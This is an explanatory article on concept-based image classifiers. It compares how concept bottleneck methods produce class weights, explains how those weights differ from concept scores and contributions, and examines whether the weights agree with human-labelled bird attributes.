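# Global concept explanations for image classifiers: comparing learned classifier weights with ground-truth attribute labels

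## Background: classifying images through named concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as a list of 200 bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from labelled photographs, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the program answered "ivory gull". Some researchers therefore build classifiers that work in two steps. The program first scores the photograph on properties with ordinary names, such as "black throat" or "striped wing", and then computes the species from those scores, using one number for each pairing of a property with a species. Papers often present these numbers as an explanation of how the model treats each species. People have also recorded, independently of any model, which species have properties such as a black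 throat, and these records may not match the model's numbers.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* lecture slides (2025) give the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour image with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, or 1.44 million numbers in total. The simplest way to get a label from these numbers is a weighted sum. Each class has its own list of weights, one per number in the image. The program multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant for the class.

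The slides give an example of this with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, so the classifier chooses "dog".

Weighted sums of raw pixels classify real photographs poorly, partly because every pixel changes when the camera moves. A neural network first passes the image through many layers of computation, which turn it into features, a much shorter list of numbers that depend on patterns in the image and change little when the subject shifts in the frame. The last layer is usually a weighted sum of these features.

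Class scores can be any number, positive or negative. The program converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In an example from the Stanford slides, the first step turns the scores 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 into 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the division turns these into 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The class with the highest score always gets the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights so that each training image's correct class gets a high probability.

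### A layer of named concepts

The features in this sum have no names, so if feature 217 has a large weight for "ivory gull", nobody can say in words what that means. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used an older idea to address this. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one output per human-chosen concept, and added a penalty during training for getting the concepts wrong. The rest of the network computed its answer from those outputs alone. They tested these concept bottleneck models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space, and on identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

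The image can affect the answer only through the concept outputs, so a person who overwrites one of them changes the answer in a way that anyone can follow. When Koh and colleagues replaced wrong concept values with correct ones at test time, accuracy on the birds rose substantially. Without such corrections, the bottleneck models were modestly less accurate than an ordinary network. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on the training method.

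The step from concepts to classes does not have to be a weighted sum. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network, in which no single number links "bone spur" to "severe". For the birds, they used one linear layer, which has a weight for each pair of concept and class. The idea of reading an explanation directly from the weights applies to this linear case.

The notation below follows Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A concept is a named visual property that a person can judge present or absent in an image. The concept score u_j is the number that the model assigns to concept j for one image. The class weight θ_jk is the learned number by which the model multiplies the score of concept j when it computes the score of class k. Each class also has a bias b_k, a constant that is the same for every image. The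 score of class k is then

s_k = Σ_j θ_jk u_j + b_k

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Softmax turns the scores s_k into probabilities as before.

The weight matrix θ contains all the class weights, with a row for each concept and a column for each class. With 112 concepts and 200 species, it holds 22,400 numbers. Methods differ in how they obtain the scores and weights. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) add the concept layer to an already trained network.

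The attribute table V has the same rows and columns as θ, but human labellers fill it in by looking at birds. Its entry V_jk records whether, or how often, they say that class k shows concept j. Entries of V lie between 0 and 1, while a class weight can be any real number. More importantly, training sets the weights in θ to predict the species as well as possible, not to record which concepts each class shows. V affects training, if at all, only through the concept scores.

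### Three birds and four concepts

This invented example shows the arithmetic. A model has three classes (American redstart, magnolia warbler and ivory gull) and four concepts. Its input is a photograph of a male redstart, a black bird with orange wing patches and a white belly. The bird's head is turned, so its throat is mostly hidden. The table lists the photograph's concept scores and the model's weights and biases.

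| Concept | Score u_j | Weight for redstart | Weight for warbler | Weight for gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black throat | 0.3 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| orange wing | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| white belly | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| striped breast | 0.1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| bias b_k | | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

For the redstart, the sum is (3.0 × 0.3) + (2.0 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.9) + (−1.0 × 0.1) − 0.15, or 0.9 + 1.4 + 0.45 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 2.5. The same calculation gives −1.0 for the warbler and 1.0 for the gull. The gull's score comes almost entirely from the white belly. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 80% for the redstart, 2% for the warbler and 18% for the gull, so the model predicts "American redstart".

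Now suppose someone asks which concept mattered most for "redstart". The example contains three candidate answers.

| Concept | Weight θ_jk | Score u_j | Contribution θ_jk u_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| black throat | **3.0** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| orange wing | 2.0 | 0.7 | **1.4** |
| white belly | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.45 |
| striped breast | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The black throat has the largest weight, the white belly has the highest score, and the orange wing has the largest product of the two. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

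### Weight, score and contribution

The class weight is the change in the class score when the concept score rises by one unit and the other concept scores stay fixed. It is the same for every photograph, which makes it a candidate for a global explanation, a statement about how the model treats a whole class. The concept score measures how strongly the model detects the concept in a particular photograph. It does not depend on the class, so the score for "white belly" would be 0.9 for every class. Multiplying the class weight by the concept score gives the contribution θ_jk u_j, the amount that the concept adds to or subtracts from the class score for that photograph. The contribution serves as a local explanation, a statement about why the model gave its answer for a single image.

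The distinction between global and local explanations is older than most concept-based classifiers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe global interpretability as knowing which patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a particular decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. They suggest that a scientist or someone looking for bias may want global knowledge, while someone who needs a decision justified wants local knowledge. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, make a similar distinction between explaining an individual prediction and explaining a class of predictions.

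Recent work on concept bottlenecks applies the distinction to the formula. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, draw the final-layer weights as a diagram of which concepts feed which classes. In one of their models, "modem" and "radio" share concepts about ports, switches and antennas, and differ mainly in that indicator lights count towards the modem and control knobs towards the radio. For single images, they multiply each weight by the concept score instead. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), which grades pain in sheep from their faces, calls its weight matrix "a global explanation" because a reader can see in it what each facial sign adds to each pain level. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) likewise splits every class score into signed concept contributions and a class bias.

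People easily confuse these quantities. Aysel and colleagues warn in particular against ranking concepts by score alone, because the weights can greatly increase or reduce a concept's effect on the class. In the example, "white belly" has the highest score but adds less than a third of what "orange wing" adds.

Ranking concepts by weight alone can also mislead, because the size of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If the model expressed "black throat" as a percentage, the score would be 30 instead of 0.3 and the weight 0.03 instead of 3.0. The contribution would still be 0.9 and every prediction would stay the same, yet "black throat" would fall from first to third place among the redstart's weights. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, questions whether it is easy to see which terms have the largest effect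 in an ordinary linear regression, and proposes a plot to help. A common remedy is to put all concept scores on one scale first. De Santis and colleagues shift and rescale each concept's scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a weight gives the change in the class score for a typical-sized change in the concept's score.

After this rescaling, a score of zero means an average amount of the concept, and a negative score means less than average. A negative weight times a negative score then makes a positive contribution, so a model can count the lack of a white throat in favour of the redstart. Readers therefore need to distinguish negative weights from negative scores in published diagrams. De Santis and colleagues, for example, print "NOT" before a concept to mark a negative weight in their class-level diagrams but a negative score in their single-image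 ones.

### Do the weights agree with what people say?

Suppose that human labellers say the redstart has a black throat, an orange wing and a white belly, but no striped breast. Its column in the attribute table V is then 1, 1, 1, 0. Suppose also that the model's column in θ is 3.0, 2.0, 0.5, −1.0. The two columns agree at least in direction, since the weights are positive for the concepts marked as present and negative for the one marked as absent. Another model might name just as many birds correctly with a weight of −3.0 for "black throat", and a reader who took that weight as a description would wrongly conclude that redstarts do not have black throats. We therefore need to check whether people say that a species has a black throat when a real model gives "black throat" a large weight for that species.

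Aysel and colleagues rebuilt the bird model of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou and listed the five most important concepts for individual test photographs. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird in the photograph has a black throat and "black throat" ranked fourth. The list ranks only contributions, so it can't explain this result. The model may have wrongly scored the throat as white. Or a negative weight may have multiplied a negative score, so that the absence of a white throat counted towards the redstart, which would be sensible. To tell which happened, one has to compare the weight itself with the label.

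One reason to classify images through named concepts is to check what a classifier relies on, since it can reach the right answer using something that merely tends to accompany the object. For example, in one of the image collections that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, pictures of wine glasses often also contain a dining table. A model trained on these pictures might put a large weight on "dining table" for the class "wine glass" and then fail to recognize a wine glass in a sink. Its accuracy on similar pictures would not reveal the problem, but comparing its weights with human descriptions of wine glasses might.

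Correcting a model depends on the weights even more directly. A person can repair a single answer by changing a concept score. In the bird example, raising "black throat" from 0.3 to 1.0 lifts the redstart's score from 2.5 to 4.6 and lowers the gull's from 1.0 to −0.4, but only for that photograph. De Santis and colleagues describe a real case in which a model misdiagnosed a harmless skin mark or some other lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero restored the correct diagnosis. Changing a class weight instead changes how the model treats every future image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue for such global edits and report a user study in which people improved models this way without retraining. But someone who deletes the weight on "white throat" because redstarts have black throats assumes that the weight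 means what its name suggests.

People may also hope to learn something from the model. De Santis and colleagues point out that machine learning systems often equal or exceed human experts, and cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A weight that contradicts the human labels could then be the most interesting one in the table, because it might reveal a visual cue that birders have overlooked. But it could equally result from a mislabelled concept or an accident of training, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

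## Methods that present class weights as an explanation

How much a reader can learn from a class weight depends on how the method produced it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) gives a single formula for the structure that most concept bottleneck models share. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's feature space. These directions turn an image's features into concept scores, and a linear layer turns the concept scores into class scores. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the directions and fit the linear layer.

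### Adding concepts to a trained network

The post-hoc concept bottleneck model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues starts with a network that already turns each image into a list of features, written z below. The network stays unchanged.

Adding a concept such as "black throat" requires photographs that show it and photographs that do not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs per concept. The network converts each photograph into features, and a linear support vector machine is then fitted to separate the two groups by a flat boundary with as wide a gap as possible. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the photographs with a black throat, is the concept activation vector, written c_j for concept j. Been Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 to test how sensitive a trained network is to a concept that the user chooses.

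The concept score measures how far an image's features extend in that direction:

u_j = (z · c_j) / (c_j · c_j)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, if z is (3, 1) and c_j is (1, 1), the score is 4 / 2 = 2.

The length of the vector affects this score and therefore the scale of the class weight. The vector (2, 2) points in the same direction but would give a score of 8 / 8 = 1. The formula also leaves out the constant that sets the boundary's position, so a score of zero does not mark the border between "present" and "absent". It also treats each concept separately, so if the vectors for "black throat" and "black crown" are nearly the same, every photograph gets nearly the same score for both.

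The last step fits the class weights. Training adjusts θ and the biases to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of −log p(correct class) + (λ / JK) Σ_j Σ_k (α |θ_jk| + (1 − α) θ_jk²)

Here J is the number of concepts and K the number of classes. The average is over the training images and is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities. The rest is the elastic-net penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. λ sets its strength, and α sets the balance between the absolute values of the weights and their squares. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty consists almost entirely of absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

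The test on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, used the same 112 attributes as Koh and colleagues. The original network named 61.2% of the birds correctly and the post-hoc model 58.8%. A concept bottleneck of the kind Koh and colleagues proposed, built on the same frozen network, reached 62.9%, but it needed about 20 times as many concept labels to match the post-hoc model's accuracy.

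To explain a class, Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the three concepts with the largest weights. For malignant skin lesions, these are "blue whitish veils", "atypical pigment networks" and "irregular streaks", which agrees with the dermatological literature. For the class "rose", the concepts are "flower", "thorns" and "red". They caution that the weights may not show a concept's causal effect on the prediction.

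### Concepts from text, and a path around the concepts

For image collections without concept labels, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP, a pair of networks trained to place images and their descriptions close together in one feature space. CLIP's text network turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector that replaces the concept activation vector, so nobody has to collect striped and unstriped photographs. To choose the words, they looked up each class name in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers", and kept the terms linked to it by five relations, including "has a", "part of" and "made of".

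On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, the 527 concepts from text gave an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 52.0% for 170 concepts learned from labelled images. The larger number of concepts may explain part of the gain. With text concepts, the classifier has to use CLIP's own image network, because the word vectors have no meaning in another network's feature space. CLIP also represents specialist terms such as "blue whitish veils" less reliably than ordinary ones.

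Even with concepts from text, the model fell well short of the original network's 70.1% on CIFAR-100. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid. After fitting the class weights, they froze them and trained a second linear classifier on the original features to correct the remaining errors. The class score becomes

s_k = Σ_j θ_jk u_j + b_k + r_k · z + d_k

where r_k and d_k are the weights and constant of the added classifier. With the 170 labelled concepts, the hybrid reached 68.0%.

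The hybrid has the same class weights as the model without the correction, so a chart of them looks the same, but they no longer determine the output by themselves. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the features, so the first part of the formula equals z · v_k plus a constant, where v_k = Σ_j θ_jk c_j / (c_j · c_j). The whole class score is then z · (v_k + r_k) plus a constant. This is a linear classifier on unnamed features, and r_k can strengthen, cancel or reverse any concept's contribution. Suppose the chart shows a weight of 3.0 for "black throat" in the redstart class, and r_k includes −4 c_j / (c_j · c_j). The black-throat score then enters the sum with a total weight of −1.0.

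Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect of a concept may differ in the hybrid. They checked how often the correction changes the prediction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that it does so mostly when the concept model has low confidence and is likely to be wrong. This is reassuring about the predictions overall, but the check did not examine individual concepts. When the researchers deleted misleading concepts from the models, accuracy improved less in the hybrid, where information about the deleted concept can remain in r_k.

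### Learning the weights with the concepts, or taking them from a finished network

In the original concept bottleneck model, the concept scores come from a network trained on images with concept labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the class weights applied to these scores. The "sequential" version fits the weights on the predicted concept scores. The "joint" version trains the network and the class weights together, so the scores can shift towards whatever helps to identify the species. The "independent" version fits the weights on the human concept labels and uses predicted scores only for new images.

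Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a bird species the same concept labels. In the independent version, the layer therefore receives the same 112 zeros and ones for every training photograph of an ivory gull, taken from the gull's column in the attribute table. Its class weights depend on the table and on the number of photographs of each species, but not on what the photographs look like. Even so, the weights need not reproduce the table.

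Koh and colleagues explained their models by changing a concept and observing the model's answer, rather than by presenting the weights. For a knee X-ray, such an explanation might be that the model would have given a milder grade if it had judged the joint space to be wide enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues described looking at the weights as a way to see what information a concept bottleneck uses.

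Two years before the concept bottleneck paper, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, had obtained concept weights without training a new classifier. The last layer of an ordinary network has one list of weights w_k for each class, with one entry per feature. Zhou and colleagues split this list into concept directions q_j and a remainder:

w_k = s_1k q_1 + s_2k q_2 + … + r_k

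Multiplying both sides by an image's features splits the class score in the same way. The coefficient s_jk then serves as the class weight, and q_j · z as the concept score. The network's predictions do not change.

Zhou and colleagues obtained the directions by training a separate detector for each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked where each concept appears. They then built the sum for each class one concept at a time, always adding the concept that left the smallest remainder. They allowed only positive coefficients because they considered negated concepts harder to understand, so an explanation can include the presence of shoes as evidence for a shoe shop but not the absence of beds.

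They drew the result as a diagram with classes on one side, concepts on the other, and lines between them whose thickness shows the coefficient. For "shoe shop", all the networks they compared had a strong link to "shoe". VGG16 also had links to "boot" and "price tag", while the older AlexNet had links to "glass" and "check-in-desk".

In one image of a living room, the remainder made up 40.2% of the class score, while "wall" supplied 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%. For scene classification with the ResNet50 network, the remainder averaged 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their concepts left most of the network's behaviour unexplained, and that even a vast list of concepts might not remove the remainder, since networks may use visual features for which people have no word. Like the hybrid, their method leaves part of the class score unnamed, but they measured that part and displayed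 it next to the concepts.

### Concept lists from a language model

Neither concept labels nor a database like ConceptNet covers every subject. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were too long or too similar to a class name or to each other. For the bird images, they asked only about important features and ended up with 211 concepts.

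This method works with any image network, unlike the version of the post-hoc model that uses text. CLIP first scores every training image on every phrase. For each phrase, the method then trains a direction in the chosen network's feature space so that its scores rise and fall with CLIP's across the same images. The measure of agreement cubes both sets of scores after standardizing them, so the images with the strongest scores count most. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped every concept whose agreement on separate images was below 0.45. The score for "a red head" therefore imitates CLIP's score for those words, without using human labels of which birds have red heads.

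With so many concepts, a full column of weights is too long to read. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the model has 4,505 concepts and therefore about 4.5 million class weights. Oikarinen and colleagues used a sparse final layer, in which most weights are exactly zero. They fitted it with the elastic-net penalty described above, again with α at 0.99, and chose λ so that each class kept between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. This left 34,550 nonzero weights in the ImageNet model. The penalty also removes concepts that add little to the others, so a zero weight does not mean that the class lacks the concept.

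Accuracy on ImageNet fell moderately, from 76.1% for the ordinary network to 72.0%. A sparse layer placed directly on the network's unnamed features reached 74.4%, so the drop comes partly from sparsity and partly from the concepts.

Oikarinen and colleagues show the weights of two similar classes side by side in a diagram where wider lines mean larger weights. "Orange" and "lemon" are both strongly linked to citrus fruit. Orange colours count towards "orange", while yellow colours and limes count towards "lemon". The diagram leaves out weights below 0.05 in magnitude; the largest are usually between 0.5 and 1. They say that such diagrams give a "global understanding" of how the model behaves.

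GPT-3 influences the weights more directly in LaBo, a method that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Language in a Bottle*. They had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, then they cut the sentences into shorter phrases and removed the class names. They selected 50 phrases for each class, favouring ones that CLIP linked to few classes and that together covered the variety of the original set. For the 200 bird species this makes 10,000 phrases, each with a weight for every species. CLIP provides the concept scores directly, by comparing the image with the phrase.

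Before training, LaBo gives each class higher weights for the phrases that GPT-3 proposed for it. The weight of "black cap" for the Arctic tern, for example, starts high if the phrase came from a sentence about terns. Training then adjusts all the weights. These starting weights help most when there are few training images. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features. With all the training images, the ordinary classifier was slightly better, at 87.4% to LaBo's 85.7%.

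The starting values still matter after training on all the images. Yang and colleagues took the five phrases with the largest weights for a sample of classes and asked people which of ten photographs of the class each phrase described. On average, people chose 24.0% of the photographs when the weights started from GPT-3's suggestions and 14.1% when they started from random values. A large final weight in LaBo can therefore reflect GPT-3's suggestions as well as the images. One of the three highest-ranked phrases for the Arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which a photograph of a bird can't show. For the Barberton daisy, one of the top phrases gives the scientific name of the dandelion.

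LaBo's weights also have an unusual scale, because the method passes them through a softmax before using them. According to the paper's text, the softmax runs over the concepts, which would make the weights for each class add up to one. In the paper's formula, it instead runs over the classes, which would make the weights for each concept add up to one. Either way, every weight is positive, so a concept can count against the tern only by adding more to the scores of other species.

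### Concepts from the network's own features

A language model can propose concepts that the images do not show or that the network never learned to detect. In the mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM), published in March 2026, De Santis and colleagues reverse the usual order by looking for directions that the trained network already uses before naming them.

The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each image's features from a few active units. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the units' total activity, which encourages each unit to respond to one recurring pattern. The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 then receives ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that do not, with the relevant regions highlighted, and proposes a short name for what distinguishes the two sets.

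De Santis and colleagues treat this name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, then train a new concept layer on these marks rather than using the unit's activity as the concept score. A sparse linear layer, fitted with the same kind of penalty as in the label-free model, then computes the classes. The weights therefore belong to a new classifier that approximates the original network, and the concept scores follow GPT-4.1's marks, which may differ from what the autoencoder's unit responded to. For moles, the model gave some weight to terms about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole misled GPT-4.1 when it named the concept.

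They also use a sparsity measure that accounts for concept scores. Their "number of contributing concepts" is the number needed to cover a set share of a class score, usually 95%. It counts positive and negative contributions by absolute value and is averaged over images and classes. In the redstart example from the previous section, the contributions were 1.4, 0.9, 0.45 and −0.1, with a total absolute value of 2.85. The three largest add up to 2.75, or 96%, so the number for that photograph and class is three, although the class has four nonzero weights. With an average of five contributing concepts, M-CBM classified 73.7% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 58.1% for the label-free model at the same setting and 76.7% for the original network.

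### Curves instead of weights

All the methods so far multiply each concept score by a fixed number. This assumes that every increase in the score has the same effect, whether the score is low or high. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, published in June 2026. Their class score is

s_k = b_k + Σ_j g_jk(u_j)

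where g_jk is a curve that gives the contribution of concept j to class k at each value of the concept score. The model is no longer linear, but it is still additive, since each concept makes a separate contribution and the class score is their sum.

The concept scores come from CLIP and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each class, the method trains a set of decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about the scores. It then uses a Hoeffding decomposition to rewrite the combined trees as a sum of functions. These functions can involve two or more concepts, but Bénard and colleagues kept only the single-concept curves in their classification tests. They discard curves that vary little across the training images, then refit the model so that each remaining curve only rises or only falls, whichever it mostly did before.

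Such a model no longer has one weight per concept and class, because the effect of raising a concept score depends on where the score starts. In an invented example, the contribution of "black throat" to the redstart's score is zero up to a concept score of 0.4, climbs steadily to 2.4 at 0.6 and then stays flat. Raising the concept score from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 2.4, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.9 adds nothing. A linear model with a weight of 2.4 would add 0.48 each time. The curve could still be reduced to a single number, such as its total height or how much it varies over the training images, but different choices could rank the concepts differently. If the curve only rises or only falls, the concept's effect still has a single sign.

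Bénard and colleagues found that many real curves have roughly this shape, with a steep change around some threshold and little change on either side. They argue that a linear model fits such curves poorly and selects irrelevant concepts to compensate. In a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 with an average of ten concepts per class, "horse's foot", "bird's foot" and "feline" counted in favour of "frog". In another test, they added irrelevant concepts with scores built from the original concepts' scores plus noise. On CUB, with an average of five concepts per class, these additions made up 72% of the concepts selected by the linear model and 24% of those selected by the Hoeffding model.

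The curves do not always make the model more accurate. With five concepts per class, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5% on ImageNet but fell from 44.1% to 40.4% on CUB. Bénard and colleagues attribute the drop on CUB to the small number of photographs per bird species, about 30, which favours simpler models.

### Which weights have labels to compare with

Comparing class weights with human judgement requires an attribute table, which concept labels alone cannot provide. For example, Broden has labels for the sofas in its own images, but Zhou and colleagues took their classes from a separate collection, so these labels do not show what share of the living rooms in that collection have a sofa.

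| Method | Basis of the concept scores | Human labels by class and concept |
|---|---|---|
| Original concept bottleneck | Human labels on the training images | Yes, for 112 bird attributes |
| Post-hoc, bird attributes | Human labels on CUB images | Yes, for the same 112 attributes |
| Post-hoc, concepts from other collections | Human labels on other images | No ready table |
| Post-hoc, concepts from text | CLIP | No ready table |
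| Interpretable basis decomposition | Human labels on other images | No ready table |
| Label-free | CLIP | For birds, after matching the phrases to attributes |
| LaBo | CLIP | For birds, after matching the phrases to attributes |
| M-CBM | GPT-4.1's marks | For birds, after matching the names to attributes |
| Hoeffding | CLIP | For birds, where a concept matches an attribute; sign of the curve only |

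Matching phrases to attributes takes judgement. CUB comes with 312 attribute labels for each photograph, which Oikarinen and colleagues did not use, to show that their method works without them. Checking their method's weight for "a red head" against these labels would require deciding whether the phrase means a red crown, a red forehead or both. LaBo's phrases are harder to match because many combine several properties. "Small white bird with a black cap" covers size, body colour and head colour, but it has a single weight, which cannot agree with one of these labels and disagree with another.

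LaBo sets its starting weights using GPT-3's list of which phrases belong to which class, so some agreement between its final weights and that list would come from the initialization.

M-CBM has a different problem because its marks come from GPT-4.1, and De Santis and colleagues say these are not ground truth. They also chose half of the images for each concept because the corresponding unit was active in them, so "black throat" can appear in a much larger share of a species' marked images than of all its photographs.

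## How these explanations are usually validated, and why attribute labels are seldom used

The bird attributes come with a table of human labels that could be compared with the class weights. Papers that present weights as explanations usually support them with other evidence: classification accuracy, the largest weights for a few classes, the measured effect of changing some weights, or people's ratings of the explanations.

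### Class accuracy

High accuracy shows that the weights and the concept scores together separate the classes, but it is weak evidence about any single weight. On CIFAR-10, Oikarinen and colleagues switched off the filters that normally discard unsuitable concepts, such as those that nearly repeat a class name. The three largest weights for "automobile" were then on "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" had a small positive weight. With the filters on, the largest weights were on four wheels and a steering wheel. The unfiltered model gave the worse explanation but was slightly more accurate, classifying 86.56% of the images correctly compared with 86.26% for the filtered model.

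Very high accuracy can be a sign that a concept model uses information beyond its concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on human attribute labels for individual bird photographs instead of on the photographs. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, even though it received a person's answer for every attribute. Reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. A model could exceed 37.5% using the attributes alone, because the labels contain errors and yes-or-no answers lose gradations that an image shows, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

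In *CBM-Bench*, a suite of tests for concept bottleneck models, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on PartImageNet, which has labels for 40 object parts and 158 classes. A classifier given the true part labels reached only about 12% accuracy, and bottleneck models restricted to yes-or-no concept outputs reached 9% to 10%. Models with graded outputs reached 71% to 75%, which suggests leakage, meaning that those outputs carried much information about the class that the part names do not express.

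Papers on bottlenecks trained with concept labels often also report concept accuracy, the share of those labels that the model predicts correctly. This measure uses human labels, but it tests only the concept scores, not the class weights. On PartImageNet, concept accuracy was 98% or 99% for every model, regardless of its class accuracy.

### The largest weights for a few classes

Printing the weights at least lets a reader judge them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues listed the top three concepts for both benign and malignant skin lesions. The benign list is "typical pigment networks", "regular streaks" and "regular dots and globules", which again agrees with medical knowledge. The model has only eight concepts, so the two lists cover most of them, and a dermatologist could check them quickly.

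The same figure would be far less informative for the bird model. Showing three concepts for each of the 200 species would cover only 600 of the 22,400 weights, or less than 3%, and papers usually show only a handful of classes. A list of the largest weights also leaves out the negative ones, so it would omit a weight of −3.0 for "black throat" in the redstart class.

Authors can also choose classes whose explanations look good. Oikarinen and colleagues guarded against this by drawing eight classes at random, four from ImageNet and four from Places365, a dataset of scenes. They concluded that the weights "look reasonable", but they had not defined beforehand what would count as unreasonable. For example, one of the scene diagrams has a negative link to "a videographer", and it is hard to say what would make that link right or wrong.

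Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closer to a systematic check with COCO-Stuff, the dataset in which wine glasses tend to appear with dining tables. Earlier researchers had recorded such pairings for 20 classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the five largest weights for these classes with the recorded pairings and concluded that the weights reveal the biases in the training images. However, the pairings show what tends to appear with an object rather than what the object looks like.

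### Changing the weights

An editing experiment tests whether changing a concept's weight has the effect its name suggests. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran two, both with MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else they show. In the first, they built ten scenarios in which the training photographs of one of five classes contained a misleading cue. In one scenario, the training photographs of cars also contained cats, while the test photographs showed cars with dogs.

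The researchers knew which concept was misleading and set its weight for the affected class to zero, which they call pruning. In another version, they also multiplied the class's remaining positive weights by a common factor to restore the total from before pruning. For example, if the class "car" had weights of 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "wheel" and 0.5 for "road", pruning "cat" and rescaling would change them to 0, 3.0 and 1.0. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model by training it further on photographs from the new setting.

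In the second experiment, thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers chose which concepts to remove in nine scenarios, such as keyboards photographed with cats. For each scenario, they saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Nobody told them which companion was misleading, and they saw no accuracies until the end. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. One control deleted the same number of concepts at random from the same ten, and another used the test images to search for the most helpful deletions.

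The table gives the average accuracies for the post-hoc model and for the hybrid, which adds a correction from unnamed features.

| Treatment | Ten scenarios, post-hoc | Ten scenarios, hybrid | User study, post-hoc | User study, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Random deletion | | | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Known concept pruned | 0.686 | 0.672 | | |
| Known concept pruned, others rescaled | 0.750 | 0.713 | | |
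| Users' deletions | | | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Deletions found with test images | | | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.824 | 0.856 |

In the ten scenarios, pruning and rescaling gave the post-hoc model almost half the gain of fine-tuning, but results varied widely. Pruning alone raised accuracy in five scenarios, changed nothing in two and lowered it in three. With rescaling added, accuracy rose in eight. For cars trained with cats, it rose from 0.62 to 0.84, as high as with fine-tuning, but for beds trained with dogs it stayed at 0.76.

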